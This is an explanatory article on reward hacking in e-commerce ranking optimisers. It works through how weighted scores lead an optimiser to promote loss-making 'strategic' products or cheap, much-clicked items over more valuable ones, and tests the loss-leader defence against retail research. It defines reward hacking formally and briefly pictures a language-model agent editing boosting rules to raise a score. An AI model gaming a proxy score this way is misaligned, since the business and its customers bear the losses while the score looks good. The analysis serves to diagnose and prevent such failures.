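# Reward hacking in ranking optimisers: promoting loss-making or low-value products to raise a weighted score

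## What a ranking optimiser maximises and what counts as gaming it

A ranking optimiser is a program that reorders search results or posts to maximise a single number. In an online shop, that number is usually a weighted score, which textbooks also call a scalarised objective. The shop measures several things it cares about, such as revenue, profit and clicks, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. The score stands in for something harder to measure, roughly the long-run good of the business and its customers, and rarely matches it exactly. Where the two differ, an optimiser can raise the score by doing things its owner would have forbidden, such as promoting products that lose money. Researchers call this reward hacking, after the "reward" that a learning program receives for each action.

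### How a search session becomes a score

*Reinforcement Learning to Rank in E-Commerce Search Engine* (Hu, Da and colleagues, 2018) describes a search on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. The customer types a query, and the engine ranks the matching items and displays the first ten or so. The customer then clicks, buys or asks for another page. For each new page, the engine ranks the remaining items again. The search ends when the customer buys something or leaves.

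The ranking often has two layers. *RL Search From Scratch*, Vlad Prytula's online textbook built around a simulated pet-supplies shop, describes both ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error). The lower layer, covered in *Chapter 5 — Relevance, Features, and Reward*, is a base relevance score that measures how well each product matches the query. It combines similarity of meaning (weighted 0.7) and shared words (weighted 0.3), plus a little random noise. The upper layer is the optimiser, which adds a positive or negative boost to each product's base score. The shop displays the products in order of the sum.

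The split exists because a learner that began with a random ordering of 10,000 products would need millions of sessions just to learn to show dog food to people who search for it. Real customers would get poor results during those sessions.

*Chapter 6 — Discrete Template Bandits* gives an example of a boost. Three products have base scores of 0.85 (dog food), 0.72 (a cat toy) and 0.68 (treats). A rule adds 5 to the score of every product that earns more than 0.4 per sale. The dog food and the treats qualify, but the toy doesn't because it loses 0.3 per sale. The new scores are 5.85, 0.72 and 5.68, so the treats overtake the toy.

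A boost of 5 is more than 20 times the standard deviation of base scores in this shop (about 0.22), so the boost decides the order and relevance only breaks ties. Prytula chose it to make the effects visible in short runs and warns against using it in a live shop. With a maximum of 0.5, only borderline items would change places. The maximum boost therefore strongly affects how much a badly chosen score can damage the results, whatever the weights are.

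### The weighted score

Once the customer has finished, the program scores the session. Prytula's formula has four terms:

R = α·GMV + β·margin + γ·strategic purchases + δ·clicks

GMV, or gross merchandise value, is the total price of what the customer bought, before subtracting costs. Margin means contribution margin, which is sales revenue minus variable costs; it is negative when the shop loses money on the sales. The strategic term counts purchases of products that the business wants to promote for reasons beyond the present sale, and the book's recurring example is cat litter. Clicks are a rough sign of engagement. The default weights are α = 1.0, β = 0.4, γ = 2.0 and δ = 0.1.

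The terms have different units, so the weights work as exchange rates between them. With the default weights, one strategic purchase adds as much to the score as $2 of sales, and one click as much as $0.10 of sales.

In the book's sample session, the shop displays five products and the customer clicks three. The customer then buys two products. One sells for $20 and makes the shop $8. The other, a bag of litter flagged as strategic, sells for $12 and loses the shop $2.

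| Term | Session total | Weight | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMV | $32 | 1.0 | 32.00 |
| Contribution margin | $6 | 0.4 | 2.40 |
| Strategic purchases | 1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Clicks | 3 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| **Score** | | | **36.70** |

Sales account for 87 per cent of the total and margin for less than 7 per cent. The $20 item contributes 23.30 of the 36.70 (20 for its price, 3.20 for its margin and 0.10 for the click). The litter contributes 13.30 (12 for its price, 2 for the strategic bonus and 0.10 for the click, less 0.80 for the loss). The third product contributes 0.10 for a click that didn't lead to a purchase. If the customer had made the same three clicks but bought only the $20 item, the shop would have made $8 instead of $6, but the score would have dropped from 36.70 to 23.50.

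The optimiser maximises the expected score, which is the average over all the customers who might have typed the query, rather than the score from a single session. Each product therefore counts in proportion to its chances of attracting a click and a purchase. Given those chances and the other weights, one can calculate the break-even weight at which two products would add the same expected score in the same position.

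Large shops use similar formulas. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall group, describes the usual industrial method. Separate models predict how likely a customer is to click on each item, add it to the cart or buy it, and how much money the item will bring in. A formula then combines these predictions into one ranking score using a small set of weights, which engineers tune by hand through repeated A/B tests (experiments that give different customers different versions of the site). Unlike Prytula's textbook formula, which scores what the customer did, the industrial formula adds weighted logarithms of the predictions and scores items before the customer sees them. In both formulas, a few weights determine how much of one goal the shop will give up for another.

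### Kinds of optimiser

The simplest learner in common use is a bandit. It picks one of a fixed set of actions, receives a reward, and updates its estimate of that action's reward in similar circumstances. The bandits in *Chapter 6* choose among eight ready-made boosting rules, which the book calls templates. One does nothing, and the other seven each favour one kind of product: profitable, own-brand, popular, expensive, cheap, discounted or strategic.

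A bandit treats each search as self-contained, an assumption that full reinforcement learning drops. *A Map of Bandits for Ecommerce* gives the example of a shop where the search results affect what the shopper does later on the product page, so the revenue from a visit depends on every page in it. Hu and colleagues modelled Taobao this way, with the search engine as the learner and the population of shoppers as its environment. They reported over 30 per cent more in total transactions than with earlier learning methods.

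A third kind, parameter search, tries out different settings. In *MODRL-TA*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined it with reinforcement learning at the Chinese retailer JD.com. They trained one learner to win clicks and another to win orders, then searched for the best pair of weights for adding the two learners' estimates together. They used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random weights, tests them, keeps the best performers, draws the next batch from near those, and repeats. The system went live on a search platform with 570 million daily users.

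A language-model agent can fill the same role. An engineer might give it access to the boosting rules and tell it to improve the score. The agent would then edit the rules, run an experiment, keep the changes that raised the score and try again.

None of these programs needs any intent to cheat. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search process that tends to move towards policies with a higher reward, which includes a loop that tries random weights and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues' system, which learns its own weights over 17 predicted quantities, shows how literally such a process can follow its objective. When they set the objective to the number of clicks over four days, the system put an average weight of 0.999 on the predicted chance of a click. When they set it to four-day GMV, that weight fell to 0.404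 and much of the rest moved to predictions of purchases above various prices. The system worked correctly both times, so if clicks were the wrong goal, the mistake was in the choice of objective.

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. It concerns policies, a policy being a complete rule for what to do in each situation; for a shop, that means which order to display for which query and customer. Let J₁(π) be the expected reward of policy π according to the proxy, the measured quantity that the program maximises, and J₂(π) its expected reward according to the true objective. The pair of objectives is hackable if the program has two policies available, π and π′, such that

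J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy but lowers what it was meant to represent. A ranking optimiser that makes such a move is reward hacking.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns nothing and is worth 2. The reward is hackable because the option with the higher reward is worth less to the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two choices of rooms conflict in this way. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe when the options are few and simple, but Skalse and colleagues also prove that no non-trivial proxy is safe once every randomised policy is available.

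Applying the definition to a shop takes some judgement, because nobody can write down the shop's true objective. If somebody could, the optimiser could maximise that instead. *Chapter 5* lists some of what a single-session score leaves out: whether customers come back, what they spend over the years, and the trust a shop loses by displaying irrelevant products. Whoever judges the optimiser has to choose and name a better measure than the score, perhaps margin over several months, and the verdict is relative to that measure.

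The definition is also strict because it counts any fall in the true objective, however small the fall or high the starting value. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. In its driving example, the base policy is typical human driving. For a shop, an obvious choice is its relevance ranking without boosts.

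The two definitions can give different results in Prytula's simulator when margin is the true objective. The rule that boosts profitable products has an average score of 5.44 per session and a margin of 0.63. The rule that boosts own-brand products has a much higher score, 7.35, and a slightly lower margin, 0.61. Switching from the profitable-product rule to the own-brand rule is a hack under the 2022 definition, if the small difference in margin is more than noise. It is not a hack under the 2024 definition, which compares the own-brand rule with the ranking without boosts, because that ranking has a margin of only 0.50. The 2022 definition is stricter and works better for choosing a score, because it exposes every conflict between the score and the goal. The 2024 definition is more practical for monitoring a live shop, where a control group of customers who get unboosted results can provide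 the comparison.

### Cases that resemble reward hacking

The two standard examples for shops both come from *Chapter 5*. In one, the optimiser boosts only loss-making litter to collect the strategic bonus. In the other, it displays many low-value products, which gains clicks but loses sales. The book gives each example one line as something that could go wrong, and reports no incident behind either. *Chapter 5 — Exercises & Labs* leaves the reader to invent numbers that would produce the second.

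Selling litter at a loss can be either a strategy or a hack, depending on what the business agreed to. The same book describes litter as a loss leader, a product that a shop knowingly sells at a loss because it expects profitable sales later. It lists a campaign to sell as much litter as possible, "even at negative margin", among the legitimate aims of a business. The business may well accept a loss on some litter for the sake of customers who return for cat food, but it presumably did not agree to fill the page with litter for people who will never come back. The formula does not distinguish the two cases, because each strategic purchase adds 2.0 whether or not the customer returns, and the hundredth adds as much as the first. A shop that wants to defend a loss-making promotion as intended should be able to point to the decision behind it and to the later sales that were supposed to cover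 the loss.

Manipulation by sellers is a separate problem. A seller who buys fake clicks or stuffs a product's title with popular search words gives the ranker false information for the seller's own gain. In the reward hacking described here, the clicks and purchases are genuine, and the optimiser finds the harmful ordering through its own search. Fraud detection helps against the seller but would not fix the litter problem. The two problems can reinforce each other. If a misleading title draws real clicks, the click term raises the product's score, and the optimiser promotes it further.

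Finally, an optimiser may simply perform badly. An incompetent optimiser has a low score, whereas a hack combines a high score with a poor result for the business, so anyone who monitors only the score will miss the hack. *Chapter 6* contains examples of ordinary poor performance. In the simulator, the rule that boosts every strategic product lost money, with an average margin of −0.13 per session against 0.50 for the ranking without boosts. Its score was also lower, 4.83 against 5.75, so an optimiser comparing the two would have chosen the ranking without boosts. Loss-making products score highest only under some combinations of price, purchase rate and weights.

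LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm tested in the same chapter, averaged a score of 5.62 over 20,000 sessions. The best fixed rule, which boosted expensive products, reached 7.56, and even doing nothing scored slightly better than LinUCB. Prytula attributes this to the bandit receiving only the type of customer and the type of query. Two searches could match on both while one returned a page full of own-brand products and the other returned almost none, so a boost that suited the first would spoil the second.

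## How a loss-making product gets promoted

A shop can check before launch whether its score rewards losses, using only the weights, the prices and the margin on each product. The shop calculates how much one sale of each product adds to the score, then compares the products that compete for the same position.

### The value of one sale

For a product with price p and contribution margin m, one sale adds

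v = αp + βm + γs

to the score, where s is 1 for a strategic product and 0 for any other. The click term cancels out as long as customers click on both products equally often.

The sample session in *Relevance, Features, and Reward* included a bag of litter that sells for $12 and loses the shop $2. Suppose it competes for a position with a bag of cat food that sells for $11 and earns $3, and that customers are equally likely to buy either. With the default weights, the two sales compare as follows.

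| | Litter | Cat food |
|---|---|---|
| Price × 1.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Margin × 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Strategic flag × 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| **Score per sale** | **13.2** | **12.2** |
| Margin per sale | −$2 | $3 |

Displaying the litter raises the optimiser's score by 1.0 per sale but costs the shop $5 of margin. Over a thousand sales, the shop takes in $1,000 more revenue but ends up $5,000 worse off. If margin is the true objective, this is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

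The two products tie when γ is 1.0, so any larger bonus ranks the litter first. Raising β above 0.6 would rank the cat food first instead.

If customers are more likely to buy one product than the other, each product's score per sale has to be multiplied by its chance of a sale. The litter scores about 8 per cent more per sale, so it keeps the position even if it sells up to about 7 per cent less often than the cat food.

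### How large a loss the score tolerates

With these weights, selling the litter adds 12 to the score for the price and 2 for the strategic bonus, while each dollar of loss subtracts only 0.4. The shop could therefore lose up to $35 on a $12 bag without the sale lowering the score. The revenue term offsets $30 of that loss, and the bonus offsets the other $5 (γ/β).

The tolerance is so large because the price enters the formula twice, once as revenue and once inside the margin. Margin is price minus variable cost, c, so the value of a sale can also be written as

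v = (α + β)p − βc + γs.

With the default weights, each dollar of price adds 1.4 to the score and each dollar of cost subtracts 0.4, so selling a product without the strategic flag lowers the score only if the product costs the shop more than 3.5 times its price.

A rival that sells as well as the litter would displace it long before the litter's loss reached $35. The cat food, for example, overtakes it once the loss passes $4.50. When two products score this closely, the bonus matters more than revenue, because it gives the litter an advantage of 2.0, while the $1 difference in price gives it only 1.0.

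A loss-making product can keep its position despite much larger losses if it also sells more often, as a product priced far below cost probably would. If customers were three times as likely to buy the litter as the cat food, the litter would keep its position until it lost about $24.80 a bag. Without the bonus, the limit would still be about $19.80. The revenue term therefore accounts for more of the tolerated loss than the strategic term, and removing the strategic flag does not make the score safe.

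A $2 loss is unusually large for Prytula's simulated shop. In *Catalog, Users, Queries*, the chapter that generates the shop's products, the shop loses 3 per cent of the price on litter on average, or a little under 30 cents a sale. The next table applies the formula to a product at the median price in each category, with the average margin for that price.

| Category | Price | Margin | Score per sale |
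|---|---|---|---|
| Dog food | $13.50 | $1.62 | 14.15 |
| Cat food | $12.20 | $1.34 | 12.74 |
| Litter | $9.00 | −$0.27 | 10.89 |
| Toys | $6.00 | $1.20 | 6.48 |

Litter is the only category that loses money, yet selling it adds 4.4 more to the score than selling a toy. Without the bonus, it would still add 2.4 more. Litter adds less than either kind of food, but the rule that boosts every strategic product often moved litter above food. This helps explain why the rule had a lower average score than the ranking without boosts.

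Some ranking objectives have no margin term, so they cannot reflect a loss. *Ranking Policy Learning via Marketplace Expected Value Estimation From Observational Data* (Ebrahimzadeh, Monga et al., 2024) describes one developed at eBay. The paper assumes that the reward from a session is never negative, although it notes that the method could be extended to negative rewards. When the marketplace's goal is revenue, the reward is proportional to the price of the item sold.

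That assumption does little harm where outside sellers own the goods and bear the losses. A retailer that copied it would score the litter at 12 and the cat food at 11. If both were equally likely to sell, the optimiser would rank the litter higher however much money it lost, unless a separate minimum margin excluded it.

The logarithmic formula that Zhang and colleagues describe has a different problem with losses. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the formula replaces any prediction below a small positive number with that number. If a shop added predicted margin as a term, a loss of one cent and a loss of $35 would receive the same penalty.

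### Why the bonus favours small packs

The strategic term adds the same bonus for every purchase, whatever its size. Suppose a 20 kg bag of litter sells for $24 and loses $4, while a 5 kg bag sells for $6 and loses $1. The large bag adds 24.4 to the score and the small one adds 7.6. Four small bags hold the same amount of litter as the large one, with the same revenue and the same $4 loss, but they add 30.4 because the bonus is added four times instead of once.

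Prytula's formula counts only whether each displayed product is bought, so four units of one product in a single order would count once. The extra bonuses come from customers who buy several different small packs, or who return for another when the first runs out.

For a single position, however, the revenue term favours the large bag, which brings in more per sale. The small bag would have to sell four times as often to win the position without the bonus, but only 3.2 times as often with it. Suppose 100 displays sell either two large bags or seven small ones. The small bags score 53.2 and the large ones 48.8, although with the small bags the shop sells 35 kg of litter instead of 40 and takes $42 instead of $48.

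A shop that wants to sell more litter could avoid this by counting kilograms instead of purchases. Counting purchases makes sense only if each purchase, however small, leads to its own profitable return visit.

### Testing the loss-leader defence

The shop may reply that it sells litter at a loss on purpose, because litter buyers come back for profitable products. The weights show how much later profit that defence requires. A dollar of margin is worth β to the score, so a bonus of γ is equivalent to γ/β dollars of margin. A bonus of 2.0 is correct only if each strategic sale brings $5 of later margin that the shop would not otherwise have earned. More generally,

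γ = β × (later margin caused by the sale).

The word "caused" is essential. Suppose litter buyers later generate $6 of margin each, all of it because they bought the litter. The litter is worth −$2 + $6 = $4 to the shop, against $3 for the cat food, and should rank first. But if two thirds of the buyers would have come anyway, each litter sale causes only $2 of later margin on average. The litter is then worth nothing, γ should be 0.8, and the cat food should score higher, at 12.2 to 12.0. The records of what litter buyers later spent would look the same in both cases.

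| Later margin caused by a litter sale | Litter's worth to the shop | Correct γ | Litter's score (cat food: 12.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | 2.4 | 13.6 |
| $5 | $3 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| $3 | $1 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| $2 | $0 | 0.8 | 12.0 |

The third row shows that even a correct bonus can leave the less valuable product ranked first. When a litter sale causes $3 of later margin, the litter is worth $1 to the shop and the cat food $3, yet the litter still scores higher because it costs the customer a dollar more. The litter outranks the more valuable cat food whenever the later margin is between $2.50 and $5.

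The calculation also assumes that cat food buyers never come back. If they do, the bonus should cover only the difference between the later margin from litter and the later margin from cat food.

Converting the $5 into sales helps show whether it is plausible. Cat food in the simulated shop earns a margin of 11 per cent of its price, so earning $5 requires about $45 of extra cat food sales, or nearly four bags for every bag of litter. Recovering the average loss on litter would take only about $2.50 of extra cat food sales. Selling litter slightly below cost could therefore be sensible, even though a bonus of 2.0 is much too high.

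Prytula gives no estimate of later sales to support the 2.0, and the $5 would be hard to reach with his simulated customers. Among the quarter of them most interested in litter, litter averages 85 per cent of their interest, and dog food, cat food and toys average 5 per cent each.

Every litter product in the catalogue also carries the strategic flag, whether or not anyone decided to sell it at a loss. If a supplier raised its prices and a profitable brand began to lose money, the brand would keep its bonus. The chapter's *Exercises & Labs* raise this possibility and suggest that an analyst check whether litter really is a loss leader or whether "something drifted".

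### What research on loss leaders supports

*The effects of banning loss-leader pricing in grocery retailing markets* (Florez-Acosta and Herrera-Araujo, 2022) reports that large supermarket chains often use loss leading. Several countries and half of the US states ban the practice because it can be a way of driving out competitors, though the evidence suggests that it need not be. A shop that defends promoting a loss-making product as loss leading should therefore check that the price is legal.

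*Do Deep Promotional Discounts Work*, from the University of Arkansas, reports a study in which the marketing professor Dinesh Gauri and his co-authors found that discounts advertised in newspaper circulars and similar places increased store traffic, sales and profits. The study covered 27 product categories in 24 branches of a grocery chain in the north-eastern United States over about a year. The University at Buffalo (2017), where one of the co-authors works, reports that the discounts worked best on things most people buy, such as milk and eggs, and better on name brands than on store brands. Litter is a weaker candidate because only pet owners buy it and half of the litter in Prytula's catalogue is own-brand.

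If a loss leader pays for itself through other purchases, shops with more to sell should offer deeper discounts. *Loss Leaders*, a study of how bookshops price bestsellers, found this pattern both in physical shops and online. Bestseller discounts were about 3.7 percentage points deeper with a one-standard-deviation increase in floor area. The study shows that retailers price as if loss leaders work, which is weaker evidence than a measured profit. It also suggests that the right weight for a loss-leader bonus depends on what else a shop sells, so it would be a mistake to copy another shop's.

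*Quantifying and Improving Promotion Effectiveness at CVS* estimated the net effect of every promotion the US drugstore chain offered in 2003 and found that more than half were unprofitable. Only about 45 per cent of the extra units sold on promotion were additional sales for CVS; the rest replaced purchases that customers would have made there anyway. For each extra unit, customers also bought an average of 0.16 units of other products elsewhere in the store.

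If litter had the same effect on other purchases and the other product were the $3 cat food, each litter sale would add about $0.48 of margin, a tenth of what a bonus of 2.0 implies. This estimate excludes return visits, which could add more.

The researchers also tested dropping the worst promotions in a controlled field experiment. They concluded that ending promotions in 15 of the worst categories would reduce sales by about $7.8 million and raise profit by about $52.6 million. An optimiser that maximised revenue alone would have kept those promotions, but one with Prytula's weights would have dropped them. Under those weights, losing a dollar of sales improves the score if it adds more than $2.50 of margin, and here each dollar of lost sales would bring almost $7 of profit.

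All of these studies concern prices and promotions, which can bring people into a shop, whereas a ranking reaches people who are already there. A higher position in the search results therefore does not necessarily bring the extra store traffic that is much of the case for loss leaders. Somebody who searches for litter would probably have found some without a boost, and somebody who searches for cat food may see litter instead of the product they wanted. Any later margin from a boost has to come from the rest of the order or from return visits.

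### Measuring the later margin

Some large retailers routinely estimate this kind of value. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Amazon that covers hundreds of customer actions, such as a first purchase in a particular category. For each action, the system estimates how much more customers spend over the next 365 days because they took it. Amazon cannot run experiments for many of these actions, so the system uses ordinary customer records.

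One model predicts each customer's spending from their characteristics and purchase history. A second model uses the same information to predict how likely the customer was to take the action. The system subtracts each prediction from what actually happened, leaving the spending and action that this information doesn't explain. The estimated effect is the slope of the unexplained spending against the unexplained action.

 

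Estimated extra spending per customer ranged from 19 to 299 across ten anonymised actions. For the weakest action, the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 36.4, so the true effect may have been zero. The estimates also depended on technical choices. For one action, the initial estimate was 844, with an interval from −244 to 1,932. It fell to about 240 after the researchers excluded customers who were almost certain to take the action or almost certain not to, and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

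A shop could use such an estimate to set γ, with some adjustments. More and colleagues report extra spending, which the shop would have to convert into margin, although they note that the method can also estimate profit. The method can correct only for differences that appear in the records. If the records don't show who owns a cat, the estimated effect of buying litter may include cat food that cat owners would have bought anyway. The estimate also averages over everyone who took the action in the past, whereas a boost matters only for customers who would not otherwise have bought litter. An estimate for a first purchase is also a poor guide to the effect of the tenth, which earns the same bonus.

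Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that a ranking signal that predicts later sales well may do little to increase them. PPC Land's *Alibaba ranking model gains 0.36% GMV in 41-day A/B test* reports their estimate that a 5 per cent increase in a score trained to predict four-day GMV would raise that GMV by 2.2 per cent. The same increase in a score trained on estimated causal effects, with a second training term for stability, would raise it by 5.3 per cent. These estimates also depend on customer records, and the researchers suggest varying the strength of the boost at random in future work. Their objective is GMV over at most four days, so it would not count the loss on a bag of litter or most return visits.

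A randomised experiment is the most direct test of whether a loss leader works. The shop boosts litter for a randomly chosen group of customers, leaves the ranking alone for the others, and compares total margin per customer over several months. Total margin includes the loss on the litter, the margin lost on cat food sales it displaced, and the profit from any return visits. If the boosted group generates less margin, the promotion loses the shop money, even if litter buyers went on to spend a lot.

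Amazon's Echo speakers show what can happen when a company relies on estimates of later value without such a check. According to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, Amazon generally sold Echo and other devices at or below cost. The company justified the devices with a metric called downstream impact, which values a product by what customers spend with Amazon after buying it. People set this value by hand, without a ranking optimiser, but it played the same role as a strategic bonus.

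The metric worked well for the Kindle, whose owners usually buy ebooks. Echo owners mostly used free functions such as alarms and weather reports. People familiar with the business said the devices team claimed the top of the estimated range, and former executives said two teams could claim credit for the same Prime subscription. The devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon replied that the division had built many profitable businesses, and that the company would keep judging products partly by how they help the rest of the company.

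Strategic bonuses can also count the same value twice. If a shop gives litter a bonus for the cat food sales it brings, and cat food a bonus for the litter sales it brings, a customer who buys both adds two bonuses to the score for one relationship. The shop should assign each dollar of later margin to only one product.

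## How cheap, much-clicked items fill the results

The comparison between litter and cat food assumed that customers click on both products equally often, so the click term cancelled out. Real products differ widely in how many clicks they get, and a cheap item with many clicks can displace one that brings in far more money. This happens when the cheap item's extra clicks add more to the score than the other item's extra revenue, even if the cheap item doesn't lose money or carry a strategic bonus.

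### The value of one display

To include clicks, the calculation has to start when the shop displays a product instead of when it sells one. Let P(click) and P(buy) be the chances that a customer who sees the product clicks on it and buys it. Each display then adds, on average,

δ·P(click) + P(buy)·(αp + βm)

to the score. For a strategic product, γ goes inside the brackets as well.

Suppose a $2 item competes for a position with a $15 item. Half of the customers who see the $2 item click on it, against a quarter for the $15 item. For both items, a share c of the clicks leads to a purchase. The example leaves out the margin term for simplicity, so the two displays are worth:

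- $2 item: 0.5δ + 0.5c × 2α = 0.5δ + αc
- $15 item: 0.25δ + 0.25c × 15α = 0.25δ + 3.75αc

The two items tie when the click weight δ equals 11αc. If α is 1 and one click in a hundred leads to a purchase (c = 0.01), they tie at δ = 0.11, or 11 cents a click. Any higher click weight ranks the $2 item first.

Dividing the revenue the shop gives up by the clicks it gains produces the same figure. Over a thousand displays, the $2 item gets 500 clicks and five sales, for $10. The $15 item gets 250 clicks and an average of 2.5 sales, for $37.50. By choosing the $2 item, the shop loses $27.50 of revenue and gains 250 clicks, or 11 cents per extra click. This shortcut works for any pair of products, even if their purchase rates differ.

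Restoring the margin term changes little in this case. If both items had a 20 per cent profit margin, the break-even weight would rise from 0.11 to about 0.12.

The gap in click rates is plausible for shoppers who care about price. In *Probability, Measure, and Click Models*, the chapter that defines how Prytula's simulated customers behave, a higher price lowers the chance of a click for anyone with a negative price preference. Ignoring the model's random variation in taste, a customer with a price preference of −1 and a 25 per cent chance of clicking on a $15 product would have about a 56 per cent chance of clicking if the same product cost $2.

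### Why no fixed range of click weights is safe

*Relevance, Features, and Reward* recommends keeping the ratio δ/α between 0.01 and 0.10 to stop the optimiser from promoting clickbait. The simulator stops with an error if the ratio falls outside this range. The default weights put the ratio at the upper limit.

In the example, whether the range is safe depends on how often clicks lead to purchases.

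| Share of clicks that lead to a purchase | Break-even δ (with α = 1) | Permitted weights that favour the $2 item |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.66 | None |
| 1% | 0.11 | None |
| 0.5% | 0.055 | Those above 0.055 |
| 0.05% | 0.0055 | All |

At the upper limit, the $2 item has the advantage once c falls below about 0.9 per cent. Below about 0.09 per cent, it has the advantage even at the lower limit. The shop cannot avoid this by setting the click weight to zero, because the code rejects that too.

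The break-even weight depends on prices as much as on purchase rates. If the two items cost $1 and $7.50 instead, it halves. At a purchase rate of 1 per cent, it drops to 0.055, well inside the permitted range.

A fixed range fails because δ/α is a price in dollars per click. Whether 10 cents is a lot depends on how much a click is worth in sales. Greminger's *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* analyses hotel searches on the travel site Expedia, where about 6 per cent of clicks led to a booking and the average hotel cost $172 a night. A click was therefore worth more than $10 in expected sales for each night of the stay, and a 10-cent bonus would hardly affect the order. For a $6 toy that customers buy after 1 per cent of clicks, a click is worth 6 cents in expected sales, so the bonus would count for more than the revenue. The ratio also depends on the unit of currency. If a shop recorded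 its prices in cents, a ratio of 0.10 would value a click at a tenth of a cent.

The guideline is no safer in the case the book uses to justify it, where two products have the same price and margin but one is flashier. Suppose both cost $10. Half of customers click on the flashy one, and 0.5 per cent of those clicks lead to a sale. A quarter click on the plain one, and 2 per cent of those clicks lead to a sale. Over a thousand displays of each, the flashy product brings in $25 and the plain one $50. The flashy product also gets 250 more clicks, so their scores are equal when each click counts for 10 cents, the guideline's upper limit. If the revenue gap were slightly smaller, counting clicks at that limit would rank the flashy product higher, even though it would still sell far less.

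The book calls its guideline a heuristic and says that a rigorous version would need assumptions about click and purchase rates. A designer can base these assumptions on the shop's records. For each type of search, the designer would pair the products that attract the most clicks with those that bring in the most revenue per display, then calculate the break-even weight for each pair. The lowest of these weights is the highest click weight that keeps the better-earning product first in every pair.

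The book's sample session makes the click term look less harmful than it is. Clicks contributed only 0.30 of the 36.70 points, but two of the customer's three clicks led to purchases. If 1 per cent of clicks led to purchases, there would be a hundred clicks for each sale on average. Those clicks would add 10 points to the score, while the sale of a $15 item would add 15.

### What a click is supposed to stand for

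Clicks have no business value of their own in Prytula's formula. Prytula includes them as a proxy for satisfaction, on the theory that customers who click more are more satisfied and more likely to return. Prytula calls this a modelling assumption and plans to replace it with a direct model of return visits in a later chapter of the book. Social media platforms similarly rank by engagement to keep users coming back, although *Ranking by engagement* (2023) observes that the most engaging content often scores low on quality.

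The test for the loss-leader defence also applies here. With the default weights, the click term is correct only if each click causes an average of $0.25 of later margin. At a purchase rate of 1 per cent, that is $25 of later margin for every sale, on top of the margin on the sale itself. A shop selling $15 products would need strong evidence to believe that its clicks produce this much later margin.

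Individual clicks are also poor evidence of satisfaction. The book points out that people click by accident, especially on phones, that misleading titles and flashy pictures attract clicks from people who then don't buy, and that some customers are satisfied without clicking at all.

### From one bad swap to a full page

One $2 item in the wrong position would do little damage, but the optimiser makes the same comparison at every position on the page, so the damage adds up.

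In the simplest model in *Probability, Measure, and Click Models*, the chance of a click is the chance that the customer looks at a position multiplied by the attractiveness of the product there. Fewer customers look at lower positions, but this reduces the clicks and sales of both products in the same proportion, so the break-even weight is the same at the tenth position as at the first. If one $2 item outscores the $15 items, a page full of similar $2 items outscores them too. The optimiser stops replacing $15 items only when the shop runs out of similar $2 items, or when the remaining ones are too irrelevant to the query for the maximum boost to lift them.

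This reasoning requires the purchase rate per click to stay the same at every position. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) supports that assumption. When Expedia randomised the order of its hotels in an experiment, a hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it but not whether they booked it after clicking.

The book's illustrative figures for attention allow an estimate of how much filling the results with cheap items could cost. In these figures, 90 per cent of customers look at the first position and 27 per cent at the fifth. If attention keeps falling at that rate, the average customer looks at 3.3 of the ten products on a page. Suppose the click rates of the $2 and $15 items apply to each product a customer looks at, and 0.5 per cent of clicks lead to a purchase. The following results are for a thousand searches with the default weights, again without the margin term.

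| | Ten $15 items | Ten $2 items |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 825 | 1,650 |
| Sales | 4 | 8 |
| Revenue | $62 | $16.50 |
| **Score** | **144** | **181** |

The score rises by about a quarter while revenue falls by almost three quarters.

That model assumes that what a customer finds at one position doesn't affect whether they look at the next. The same chapter describes a more realistic one, the cascade model, in which customers work down the page and stop once a click satisfies them. An unsatisfying product then has a further advantage, because the customers it fails to satisfy go on to click on other things.

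Suppose a page has ten products, and customers click on half of those they look at and stop once a click satisfies them. If 80 per cent of clicks satisfy the customer, the average customer clicks 1.2 times and 99 per cent of customers leave satisfied. If only 10 per cent of clicks satisfy, the average customer clicks 4.0 times and 40 per cent leave satisfied. The worse page gets more than three times as many clicks, so with the default click weight it could bring in 27 cents less revenue per search and still score higher.

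The value of a single display leaves out this effect because it counts only clicks on the product itself. To include it, subtract the score the shop can expect from the rest of the page, multiplied by the chance that the product satisfies the customer and ends the search. An optimiser that learns from the scores of whole sessions will learn, without this calculation, that pages of unsatisfying products score well.

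The size of the effect depends on what makes customers stop searching. If they stop only when they buy something, and purchases are rare, the effect almost disappears. On the same ten-product page, raising the purchase rate from 1 to 2 per cent of clicks would reduce the number of clicks by only about 2 per cent. The effect is large when a good result ends the search without a purchase, for example because the customer has found the right product and wants to think about it. A shop that records only purchases would count those customers as having left with nothing.

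Prytula's simulator uses a third model, which tracks each customer's patience. Clicking on an appealing product raises patience, passing over a product lowers it by 0.2, and buying one lowers it by 1.2. The session ends if patience falls below −2, if the customer fails to look at the next product, or after three purchases. Buying something therefore makes simulated customers less likely to keep browsing, as in the cascade model, but the immediate effect is modest. The loss of 1.2 reduces the chance of looking at the next product by at most 6 percentage points.

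### When cheap items serve customers better

Cheap products can appear near the top of the page without any gaming. The Expedia data are good evidence on this because the site ordered hotels at random in about 30 per cent of searches. Without randomisation, it would be hard to tell whether a hotel got more bookings because it was near the top or was near the top because people liked it.

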